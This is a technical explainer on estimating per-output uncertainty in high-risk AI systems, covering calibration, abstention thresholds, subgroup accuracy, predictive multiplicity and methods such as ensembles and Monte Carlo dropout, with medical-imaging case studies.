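# Estimating the Uncertainty of Each Output in High-Risk AI Systems

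## What the safeguard is and the terms it uses

Uncertainty estimation, also called uncertainty quantification, means computing how likely each output of a machine-learning model is to be wrong. A system with such estimates can withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. These estimates are useful because a model may be accurate on average and still highly uncertain about specific people, as Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*.

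In an example from eye disease screening, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a standard image classifier on photographs of the retina in nine categories, one of them normal (*Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*). It did well on 2,010 new photographs from the same categories, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 92.20%. But a classifier of this type can only output categories it was trained on. If a retina has a disease outside the nine, the classifier still outputs one of the nine, sometimes with a high probability, and in the same form as a correct diagnosis.

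Wang and colleagues then built a version that also outputs an uncertainty score, and marked every image scoring above 0.1158 for an ophthalmologist to check. Of 1,380 photographs showing diseases outside the nine categories, 86.67% scored above that threshold. The other 184 or so would have received a diagnosis that could not be correct. The system also marked 9.75% of the ordinary photographs as uncertain. It had classified most of those correctly (8.06% of all the test images), so in roughly five of every six of these referrals, the ophthalmologist would only have confirmed a correct diagnosis.

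### The four steps

Systems differ a great deal in how they arrive at the score, but the safeguard around it usually takes the same form:

1. The system computes an uncertainty score for the output it has just produced.
2. It corrects that score with a rule that its developers fitted beforehand on labelled cases, meaning cases with known answers.
3. It compares the result with a threshold, which the developers also chose in advance.
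4. It acts on the comparison. Below the threshold it releases the output. Above it, the system can widen the output (a range or several labels in place of a single answer), withhold it, or refer the case to a person.

A Dutch study of breast-cancer screening comes close to this scheme. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues used 41,469 old mammography exams to work out what would have happened if an AI system had read some of them alone. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the procedure. For each exam, the AI produced a probability of malignancy and a separate uncertainty score. Verboom added the score because neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability is not always a good guide to its own reliability. The AI's answer, whether "normal" or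 a recall for further tests, stood if the uncertainty score was low, and two radiologists read the exam as usual if it was high. The researchers chose their thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

The AI could have handled 38% of the exams alone. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. These results come from stored exams, and Verboom wants a prospective trial before anyone draws conclusions about radiologists' reading time.

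The approach sends an AI error to radiologists only if the uncertainty score is high, as two exams show. One 67-year-old woman had an invasive cancer that the AI scored too low for a recall. Her exam's uncertainty score was 0.86, so it would have gone to the radiologists, who had recalled her when they originally read it. A 52-year-old woman had an early cancer, a ductal carcinoma in situ, that the AI also scored too low. Her exam's uncertainty score was 0.57, which counted as certain, so no radiologist would have reviewed it. RSNA describes this as the only cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed under the combined strategy. One of the two original radiologists had missed it too.

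### Average accuracy, confidence and the uncertainty score

Average accuracy is the share of outputs in a whole test set that are correct. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a classifier to sort small colour photographs into ten classes and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The classifier got 708 wrong, so its average accuracy was 92.92%. The study used only one dataset and one training run, so its figures are used here more to illustrate the calculation than as evidence about other systems.

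An average can make a system look better than it is. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that predicts features of brain tumours from MRI scans. The system was right about one genetic marker in 90% of cases, but 205 of the 230 patients had the same result for that marker, so predicting that result for every patient would have been right in 89% of cases.

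Confidence is the probability of being correct that a system attaches to one output. Suppose a classifier spreads its probability over three diagnoses as 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. It outputs the first diagnosis, and its confidence is 0.70. An uncertainty score runs in the opposite direction and is higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. The simplest one is 1 minus the largest probability, so 0.30 in this case. Another is entropy, which takes in the whole spread:

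H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, the three probabilities above have an entropy of 0.80, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. A value of 0.80 means little without other outputs to compare it with, and it is not a probability of error.

Researchers use the term "confidence" loosely. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, uses it for any number that rises as a prediction becomes more likely to be correct. The number itself can be right or wrong only when "confidence" has the narrower meaning of a probability.

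Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Checking it requires many outputs, because a single output is either correct or incorrect. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) illustrates this with retinal scans: if a calibrated system gives each scan in a group an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten of those eyes are diseased. The probability matters even when it does not change the label. A doctor would probably treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, though neither is likely to be ill.

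For the correction in step 2, developers need a calibration set, a collection of labelled cases that they keep out of training and use to correct scores or set thresholds. If the system gives 200 of those cases a confidence of 0.90 but gets only 160 of them right, the developers can have it report 0.80 instead. Gogulapati trained on 45,000 images and kept a separate 1,000 for choosing thresholds.

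### What a threshold does to the errors

Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to answer. Average accuracy no longer describes the performance of a system that can abstain, so two figures replace it. The answer rate is the share of inputs that the system answers itself. The error among answered cases is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Gogulapati used entropy as the score and chose a threshold meant to keep the error rate among answered cases below 5%. The system then answered 8,482 test images (84.82%) and got about 174 of them wrong (2.05%). The 1,518 images it withheld contained the remaining errors, about 534, and nearly a thousand correct answers. About one in three withheld outputs was wrong, compared with one in 49 released outputs. The share of images answered and the error rate among those answers should be reported together, because a system can reach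 a very low error rate by answering almost nothing.

Papers on abstention, such as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), call the answer rate "coverage". In work on prediction sets and intervals (the widened outputs of step 4), "coverage" instead means the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the true answer.

How good a trade-off a threshold can achieve depends on ranking quality, which is how well the scores place wrong outputs above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong outputs have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong output has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is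 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong output scores higher than every right one. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) notes that at 0.5 the score carries no information about correctness.

For the brain-tumour marker with 90% accuracy, the AUROC was 0.84. For tumour grade, the same system was right only 71% of the time, but its uncertainty score still ranked errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. Accuracy and ranking quality can diverge, so a developer has to measure both. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues warn that AUROC can look too good when errors are rare, as they are in very accurate systems.

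The mammography study uses the same measure, area under the curve (AUC), for how well the AI separated women with cancer from women without, not for how well the uncertainty score separated wrong outputs from right ones. The AUC was 0.96 on the exams the AI was certain about and 0.87 on the rest.

Correcting a score does not usually improve how it ranks cases. *COVER* (2026), a paper on classifying sleep stages, explains that a strictly increasing correction keeps the cases in the same order, so thresholds can only select the same groups of cases as before. For example, changing every 0.90 to 0.80 and every 0.70 to 0.60 makes the scores more accurate, but the errors keep the same positions in the ranking.

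### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Textbooks divide uncertainty by its source. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or missing information in the input, and more training data would not remove it. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) gives the example of a camera that inspects manufactured parts. A speck of dust and an impurity look the same from the camera's angle. More labelled pictures will not help the model tell them apart, but a person can turn the part over and look again.

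Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited training data or a poor model. Valdenegro-Toro imagines a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one picture of a cat. It works acceptably on dogs but fails on many cats. Adding more cat pictures and retraining the classifier reduces this uncertainty.

The distinction is appealing because it seems to help developers decide whether to collect more examples or measure something else. But the boundary between data uncertainty and model uncertainty depends on what is measured. A coin toss is pure chance to someone who sees only the coin. If they also measure how the hand throws it, the remaining uncertainty is, as Henning points out, about the physics, which a model could learn from data. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in statistical terms, writing that recording more about each case may lower data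 uncertainty while raising model uncertainty.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, find no universally accepted definition of either data uncertainty or model uncertainty. In practice, estimates of the two often rise and fall together, according to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), so a high value for one may partly reflect the other.

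The brain-tumour study suggests that separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty may not help much in catching errors. For the genetic marker, the combined uncertainty detected errors with an AUROC of 0.84. The data part alone did equally well, while the model part alone reached only 0.68. Across all the tasks, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found no consistent gain in error detection from separating the two. The study covered only one system and fewer than 240 test patients, but its results are a reason to ask for evidence when a developer presents the separation as a safety feature.

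### Output uncertainty and benchmark error bars

Published test scores often carry an error bar, which is different from the uncertainty of an output. For example, an accuracy of 92.92% on 10,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92.4% to 93.4%. This interval shows how far the measured accuracy may be from the accuracy over all images of that kind. Testing on four times as many images would halve the interval's width but would not make any individual image easier to classify.

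*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of average accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A hospital choosing between two products needs to know this, but a radiologist can't use it to judge the output for an individual scan.

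### What "high-risk" means

In ordinary usage, a high-risk system is one whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. Chakraborti and colleagues use the term "high stakes" and name healthcare, defence and security, and banking and finance as areas where AI tools inform consequential decisions about individuals. In EU law, a high-risk AI system is one in a category listed in the 2024 AI Act.

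The uncertainty score does not account for the stakes. Henning compares it to a 20% chance of rain, which means something different for a wedding than for a walk. Likewise, a 5% chance of error may be tolerable when a system sorts holiday photographs but far too high when it sends a patient home. People have to account for that difference when they set the threshold.

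## Why an accurate model can be unreliable on particular inputs

An uncertainty score can separate good outputs from bad ones only if the model is more reliable on some inputs than on others. These differences can be very large, but average accuracy hides them because it weights each kind of input by how common it is.

Suppose that kind k makes up a share w_k of all inputs, and that the model is right on a share a_k of them. Then:

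average accuracy = Σ w_k a_k

A kind can be as narrow as a single set of input values x. Then a(x) is the probability that the model is right about a case with exactly those values. This probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because two patients with identical records may have different diseases.

Take 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are hard:

| Kind of case | Cases | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
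| Routine | 9,000 | 98% | 180 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 68% | 320 |
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |

Suppose a model is 98% accurate on routine cases, which make up 90% of its inputs, and 68% accurate on hard cases, which make up the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95, so it makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. The hard cases account for 320 of those errors, and an output for a hard case is 16 times as likely to be wrong as an output for a routine one.

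Rarer inputs have even less effect on average accuracy. If one kind of input makes up a share w of cases and accuracy on it changes by d, the average changes by w × d. For example, if a disease affects one case in 1,000 and an update to the model takes its accuracy on that disease from 95% to zero, average accuracy drops from 95% to 94.905%. On a test set of 10,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 percentage points either side of the measured accuracy, so the test would almost certainly miss the change.

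### Where the differences come from

Chakraborti and colleagues give several reasons why a mostly accurate model can make poor predictions about some people. One is that the training data contains few people like them. Rare diseases produce few examples, and there may be less data on some populations, such as people in deprived areas.

Missing data has a similar effect. If only some patients have had a genetic test, the model has fewer test results to learn from, and it has less information when it makes a prediction about an untested patient.

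A model can also extrapolate, or apply a pattern outside the range of its training data. For example, a model trained on adults might flag a newborn's normal heart rate of 130 as alarming. Extrapolation becomes more common under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

Other cases are hard for any model. An early tumour, for example, may be too faint in the image to tell from healthy tissue. This is data uncertainty, whereas the uncertainty about rare diseases and newborns is model uncertainty.

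### Groups hidden in the test set

Test sets seldom have labels for all these kinds of case. A collection of X-rays may record only "fracture" or "no fracture", although some fractures are much easier to see than others. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification and measured its effects in three sets of medical images.

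One model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. When a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, the model turned out to have detected only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 through the neck of the thigh bone, a less common type. Going by these percentages, about 4 of the 12 fractures it missed were subtle, though subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total.

The consequences could be more serious for a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC for separating collapsed lungs from other images was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and found that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain but only 0.77 for those without, apparently because the model had learned to rely partly on the tube. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall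 AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated, rather than the model's worse performance on those without drains, who most needed a diagnosis.

Some apparent failures come from the labels. On X-rays of bones and joints, a third model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The people who labelled that dataset had marked only 60% of the images with joint disease as abnormal, so some of the outputs counted as errors may have been correct.

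Sorting a test set by hand takes a radiologist a long time, so researchers also search automatically for groups of images on which a model is less accurate. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of search to a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The model was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. Its accuracy differed modestly when the images were split by recorded attributes: 88% for men and 87% for women, and 91% for younger patients and 84% for those over 60.

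The researchers then ran an algorithm that clustered the images by their visual features, taken from a general-purpose image model, and by the heart model's predictions. Accuracy in the 15 resulting groups ranged from 61% to 92%. In the worst group, the heart model reported an enlarged heart in almost every image. About 61% of those images did show one, so the model was no more accurate than answering yes every time.

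Part of that gap comes from the method, because an algorithm that clusters images by the model's predictions is likely to produce a group in which nearly all the predictions are positive. But many of the groups also matched features a hospital could check, such as the angle of the X-ray or the presence of tubes and wires.

Accuracy can mislead even within a group. In a cluster that included many men with a high body mass index, the model was right on 89% of the images, slightly above its overall average, but it found only about 10% (±10 percentage points) of the enlarged hearts. Few people in this cluster had the condition, so the model could achieve high accuracy by predicting no enlargement for almost every image.

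Language models can be just as uneven. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health advises people on how urgently they need care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians. But it understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies and overstated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases. If most users had problems of intermediate urgency, its average accuracy would look good despite its errors on emergencies.

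### Equally accurate models, different answers

The answer a person gets can also depend on arbitrary choices in how developers trained the model. Suppose two models make yes-or-no decisions about the same 100 people and each gets five wrong, so both are 95% accurate. If they have no errors in common, they disagree about ten people, and the outcome for those ten depends on which model the developer released.

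The name for this is predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose it as a measure of how reliable a system is for one person, which they argue could help developers comply with the Act. Their method needs a collection of models that are all about as accurate as the best one. Researchers call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If g₀ is the best model and ε is a tolerance that the developer chooses, a model g belongs to the set when:

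accuracy(g) ≥ accuracy(g₀) − ε

For a yes-or-no decision about a person x, let n₁ be the number of models in the set that answer yes and n₀ the number that answer no. The conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority:

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

If 130 of 200 models approve a loan application and 70 reject it, the conflict ratio is 70/200, or 0.35. The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. Calculating it doesn't require the correct answer, so a developer can do it for new cases. Ensembles, which are groups of models run side by side, use the same kind of disagreement as an uncertainty score.

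Building the set is the difficult part because nobody can train every possible model. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared several shortcuts on artificial data for which they knew the correct conflict ratios. Each data point was a pair of numbers. Half of the points lay near (0, 0), with the label 0, or near (10, 10), with the label 1. The other half lay near (5, 5), with the two labels mixed at random. A good set of models should split evenly on the points in the middle and agree on all the others.

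The researchers trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, and varied the trees' depth and other settings. When all 10,000 trees were trained on the same 8,000 points, they tended to give the same answers in the middle, so the conflict ratios were much too low. When each tree was trained on 8,000 fresh points, the ratios were about right.

Few developers can collect fresh data thousands of times, so the researchers also tried bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples, with repeats, from the existing data. This worked nearly as well, even with only 200 trees. Its main weakness was in identifying the points with the highest conflict.

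The researchers repeated the comparison with data on real people from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey. Each tree used 13 facts about a person, such as age, sex and schooling, to predict whether that person had a job. The researchers tried six ways of varying the training data and trained 253 trees for each, using samples of up to 7,000 people. The best tree was right 77.6% of the time.

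Nobody knows the true conflict ratios for real people, so the researchers could only compare the six approaches with each other. Trees all trained on the same sample again showed the least conflict. Bootstrapping found more people with a conflict ratio above 0.4 than even fresh data did. Randomly leaving out one of the 13 facts for each tree was less effective.

These two experiments defined "about as accurate" loosely. With a tolerance of 0.1, a tree that was right 67.6% of the time counted as comparable to one that was right 77.6%. Few developers would release the weaker tree, so some of the measured conflict probably came from models that nobody would use. But the researchers also tested two other types of model on the survey data with a tolerance of only 0.02, and varying the training data again exposed more conflict.

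Conflicting predictions may affect a large share of people. For a dataset on whether defendants reoffended within two years, an exhaustive search found more than two million acceptable small decision trees. For 52% of the defendants, at least one tree disagreed with the others. A shortcut that used only 500 trees found conflict for 48%. One disagreeing tree is enough to count as a conflict, so both figures include many defendants about whom almost all the trees agreed.

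### When all the models agree

When there are only two possible answers and the models disagree, some of them must be wrong. If 130 models approve a loan and 70 reject it, at least 70 are wrong, whichever answer is correct. The conflict ratio is therefore the minimum share of models that are wrong about that person. A conflict ratio of zero doesn't mean the models are right, because all 200 could be making the same mistake.

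In the artificial data, the trees trained on the same 8,000 points mostly agreed with each other in the middle region, even though the labels there were random and any answer had a 50% chance of being right. They agreed because they had learned the same chance patterns in that sample. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the set of models was too narrow.

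Training models on more varied data reduces the errors they share but doesn't eliminate them. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), a study of how similarly accurate models distribute scarce resources, counted the qualified people whom every model in a set rejected. In one scenario, there were places for 25% of the population and only 19% qualified, so every qualified person could have been accepted. When the models differed only in the order in which they saw the training data, all of them rejected the same 12% of qualified people. The figure was 8% with bootstrapped data and 5% with different sets of input features. Each of these people would have had a conflict ratio of zero even though the decision was wrong.

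Language models from different companies also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, so they may not be better at catching each other's mistakes.

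A vote among models can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. (To know which model is best, of course, someone first has to test them all on labelled questions.)

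*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 32 real patient cases chosen for their difficulty. All seven systems failed on 11 of the cases. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice questions, most of the systems picked the same wrong option. No system expressed doubt about any case it failed, so a doctor who checked one system's answer against another's would often have been falsely reassured. The researchers caution that failure rates on these difficult cases are not everyday error rates.

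Agreement among a model's repeated answers gives some indication of whether they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 50 times. In all 12 comparisons, greater agreement among the 50 answers went with greater accuracy, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On one set of graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of the full-size model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

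### Accuracy by subgroup

Reporting accuracy separately for each group of people or type of input can reveal faults that average accuracy hides and that developers can fix. Bissoto and colleagues noticed that one of the groups on which their model did worst contained many X-rays with pacemakers, so they retrained the model to do better on that group. On images with pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on people with the condition and on people without it) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

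Developers rarely publish such figures. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the US, in which developers had reported on age subgroups for fewer than 19% of devices and provided information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

The choice of measure can also determine whether a gap is visible. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers 117 models in two hospitals. Within either hospital, no model's AUROC for detecting medical findings differed significantly by race. But when each model used a single threshold for everyone to turn its scores into a yes or no, 107 of the models had significantly different false positive rates by race in one hospital. The median gap was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

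Accuracy is hard to measure in small subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reports results for 45,602 women, but 25 of the 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers, and the subgroup screened on Siemens machines had only 35. In that subgroup, the AI arm's estimated sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points below the human arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. The gap could be due to a serious fault or to chance.

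Analysts who compare many groups are also likely to find some gaps that aren't real. With 29 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for such comparisons, lists this risk alongside small samples and differences between groups in how common a condition is. Stricter significance tests reduce false alarms but make real gaps harder to detect.

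Narrower groups would describe individuals better, but the number of test subjects in each group falls quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 people would have about ten people per combination on average.

A subgroup's accuracy is also an average. In the example of 10,000 cases, suppose the developer can recognise the 1,000 hard cases in advance and refers all of them to a person. The error rate among the released outputs falls from 5% to 2%. However, 680 of the referred outputs were correct, and the system still releases 180 wrong outputs for routine cases. To do better, the system needs a score that separates right outputs from wrong ones within each group.

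Developers also have to check that score by subgroup. In the worst group of the enlarged-heart study, Bissoto and colleagues found that the model's confidence was systematically too high, and they could not explain this with any recorded attribute. A threshold on the model's confidence would probably have let many of that group's errors through. The subgroup analysis exposed the problem, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest referring cases from such groups to a specialist even when nobody knows what causes the errors.

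## Estimating uncertainty in classifiers and numerical predictors

To flag individual errors, a system needs a score it can compute without knowing the right answer. Some methods take the score from a single run of one model. Others run many slightly different models and measure how much their outputs vary. This takes more computation but can reveal uncertainty that one model's probabilities don't reflect.

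### Softmax probabilities

Most neural-network classifiers already output probabilities. The last layer produces one number z_k for each category, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An uncertainty score based on the largest probability takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes the probabilities.

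Softmax probabilities mainly reflect data uncertainty. If half of the faint shadows in the training scans were tumours, a well-trained classifier gives the next faint shadow a probability of about 0.5 of being a tumour. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work which concluded that the entropy of these probabilities reliably captures only data uncertainty.

However, an unfamiliar input can also get a high probability, as with the retinal diseases outside the nine categories. If such an input doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, the top probability rises to 0.87. Softmax probabilities are often too high on familiar inputs as well, but developers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number.

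Even so, softmax ranks errors on ordinary inputs about as well as most other methods. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods, including plain softmax, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Most had an AUROC within 0.014 of plain softmax. A developer who uses a method that needs more computation than softmax should therefore check that it performs better.

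### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run each input through the network T times, with different units switched off each time. The spread of the T outputs estimates the model uncertainty.

A numerical predictor can output both a mean μ_t and a variance σ_t² on each run. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, combines the runs like this:

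prediction: μ = (1/T) Σ μ_t

model uncertainty: (1/T) Σ (μ_t − μ)²

data uncertainty: (1/T) Σ σ_t²

Suppose three runs predict a blood pressure of 118, 120 and 125, with variances of 30, 36 and 39. The prediction is 121, the model uncertainty is 8.7 and the data uncertainty is 35. The total variance is 43.7, so the standard deviation is 6.6.

The developer trains only one network but has to run it many times for each output. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) used 50 runs per output, so each prediction took about 50 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

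Earlier research summarised in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found that Monte Carlo dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty and can give very low uncertainty estimates for inputs far from any training data. The spread of outputs across runs also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. At a rate of zero, all the runs are identical and the estimated model uncertainty is zero, however little data the network was trained on. De Jong and colleagues found that the rate substantially affected how well the estimate worked.

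### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Where the training data allows more than one solution, the networks tend to learn different ones, so the spread of their outputs indicates model uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict the results of simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. It reports the mean of the ten predictions, plus or minus two standard deviations.

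An ensemble of ten networks takes ten training runs, and all ten networks must run for every output. A shallow ensemble takes less compute because its members share all layers except the last few.

Ensembles miss any error that all the members share, as with the decision trees that had learned the same chance patterns. This problem can be worse in image classifiers today, because developers often start from a network already trained on a large collection of images. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the estimates of model uncertainty were far smaller than for networks trained from scratch. Pretraining adds information, so some of the drop may reflect a real reduction in uncertainty, but the networks also differ less because they start from the same weights.

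### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

For a classifier, developers can split an ensemble's uncertainty with entropy. If p_m is the set of probabilities from member m and p̄ is the average over all M members, then:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + disagreement

The term on the left is total uncertainty. The members' average entropy represents data uncertainty, and their disagreement, formally called mutual information, represents model uncertainty. With base-2 logarithms, these quantities are in bits, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The formula also works with Monte Carlo dropout, using its repeated runs as the members.

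Consider two scans for which an ensemble gives the same average probability of a tumour, 0.5:

| Outputs of the members | Total | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The value of 0.08 is the entropy of a 99-to-1 split: −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01.

When all the members of an ensemble give a tumour probability of 0.5, they have probably learned that scans like this one show a tumour about half the time. More training data of the same kind would not reduce this uncertainty, but a sharper scan or a biopsy could, because it adds information about this patient.

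When some members output 0.99 and others 0.01, each output indicates that the scan is easy to classify, but the training data was not enough to determine which classification is right. A specialist who recognises the condition may be able to determine this from the same scan, and adding labelled examples of the condition to the training data should reduce the disagreement. A second, equally clear scan would probably produce the same split.

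The split case is also more dangerous for a system that runs only one network. A single ensemble member would give 0.99 or 0.01, and that output would pass almost any confidence threshold despite a good chance of being wrong. An output of 0.5 would be flagged whether it came from one network or the whole ensemble.

De Jong and colleagues give a similar pair of examples, in which a person is asked about an unfamiliar object but a new picture is taken of a hidden one. They argue that sending an image with high data uncertainty to a person does not produce a better answer, but this holds only if the person sees only the image. They acknowledge that users often have information the model lacks.

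The entropy formula can misclassify uncertainty when every member outputs 0.5. With two possible answers, total uncertainty cannot exceed 1 bit, so if the members' average entropy is 1 bit, their disagreement must be zero. If a scan shows something entirely new and every member outputs 0.5, the formula counts all the uncertainty as coming from the data, when in fact the members are uncertain because they were never trained on such a scan.

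### Evidential networks

Evidential networks are designed to make the same distinction in a single run. Instead of one set of probabilities, an evidential network outputs a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. An ensemble can only approximate this distribution with its few members.

Evidential classifiers use a Dirichlet distribution over the category probabilities, with one positive parameter α_k for each category. The average probability of category k is α_k / S, where S is the sum of the parameters, and the distribution becomes narrower as S grows. With two categories, parameters of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an average of 0.5. With (1, 1), every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, so model uncertainty is high. With (50, 50), about 95% of the distribution lies between 0.40 and 0.60, so model uncertainty is low even though the two categories are about equally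 likely.

Training the network to output the right S is difficult because each training example has a label but no record of how uncertain the model ought to be about it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that the distributions with the lowest training loss put all their weight on a single point, which would mean no model uncertainty. Developers can prevent this by stopping training early and adding a term that rewards wider distributions, but then the width depends partly on those choices.

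Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that the resulting measure of model uncertainty is relative, not absolute, so it might rank inputs sensibly even if the numbers have no meaning on their own. For numerical predictions, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, similarly call the method a heuristic. But not all of the theoretical criticism holds up, since *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reports errors in the proofs of one early critique.

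On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that two evidential classifiers ranked errors considerably better than other methods. But these classifiers were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy.

### Gaussian processes and other distance-based methods

A Gaussian process bases each prediction on how similar the input is to the training examples, so its uncertainty grows as it moves away from them. A function called the kernel measures similarity, from 1 for identical inputs down to 0 for very different ones. If k(x) lists the similarities between a new input x and each training example, the model uncertainty at x is:

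variance(x) = 1 − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K contains the similarities among the training examples, σ² is the variance of the noise in their labels, I is the identity matrix, and 1 is the variance before the model has seen any data. With one training example and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula becomes 1 − s²/1.01, where s is the similarity to that example. This gives a variance of 0.01 when s = 1, 0.64 when s = 0.6 and 1 when s = 0. Data uncertainty is represented separately by σ².

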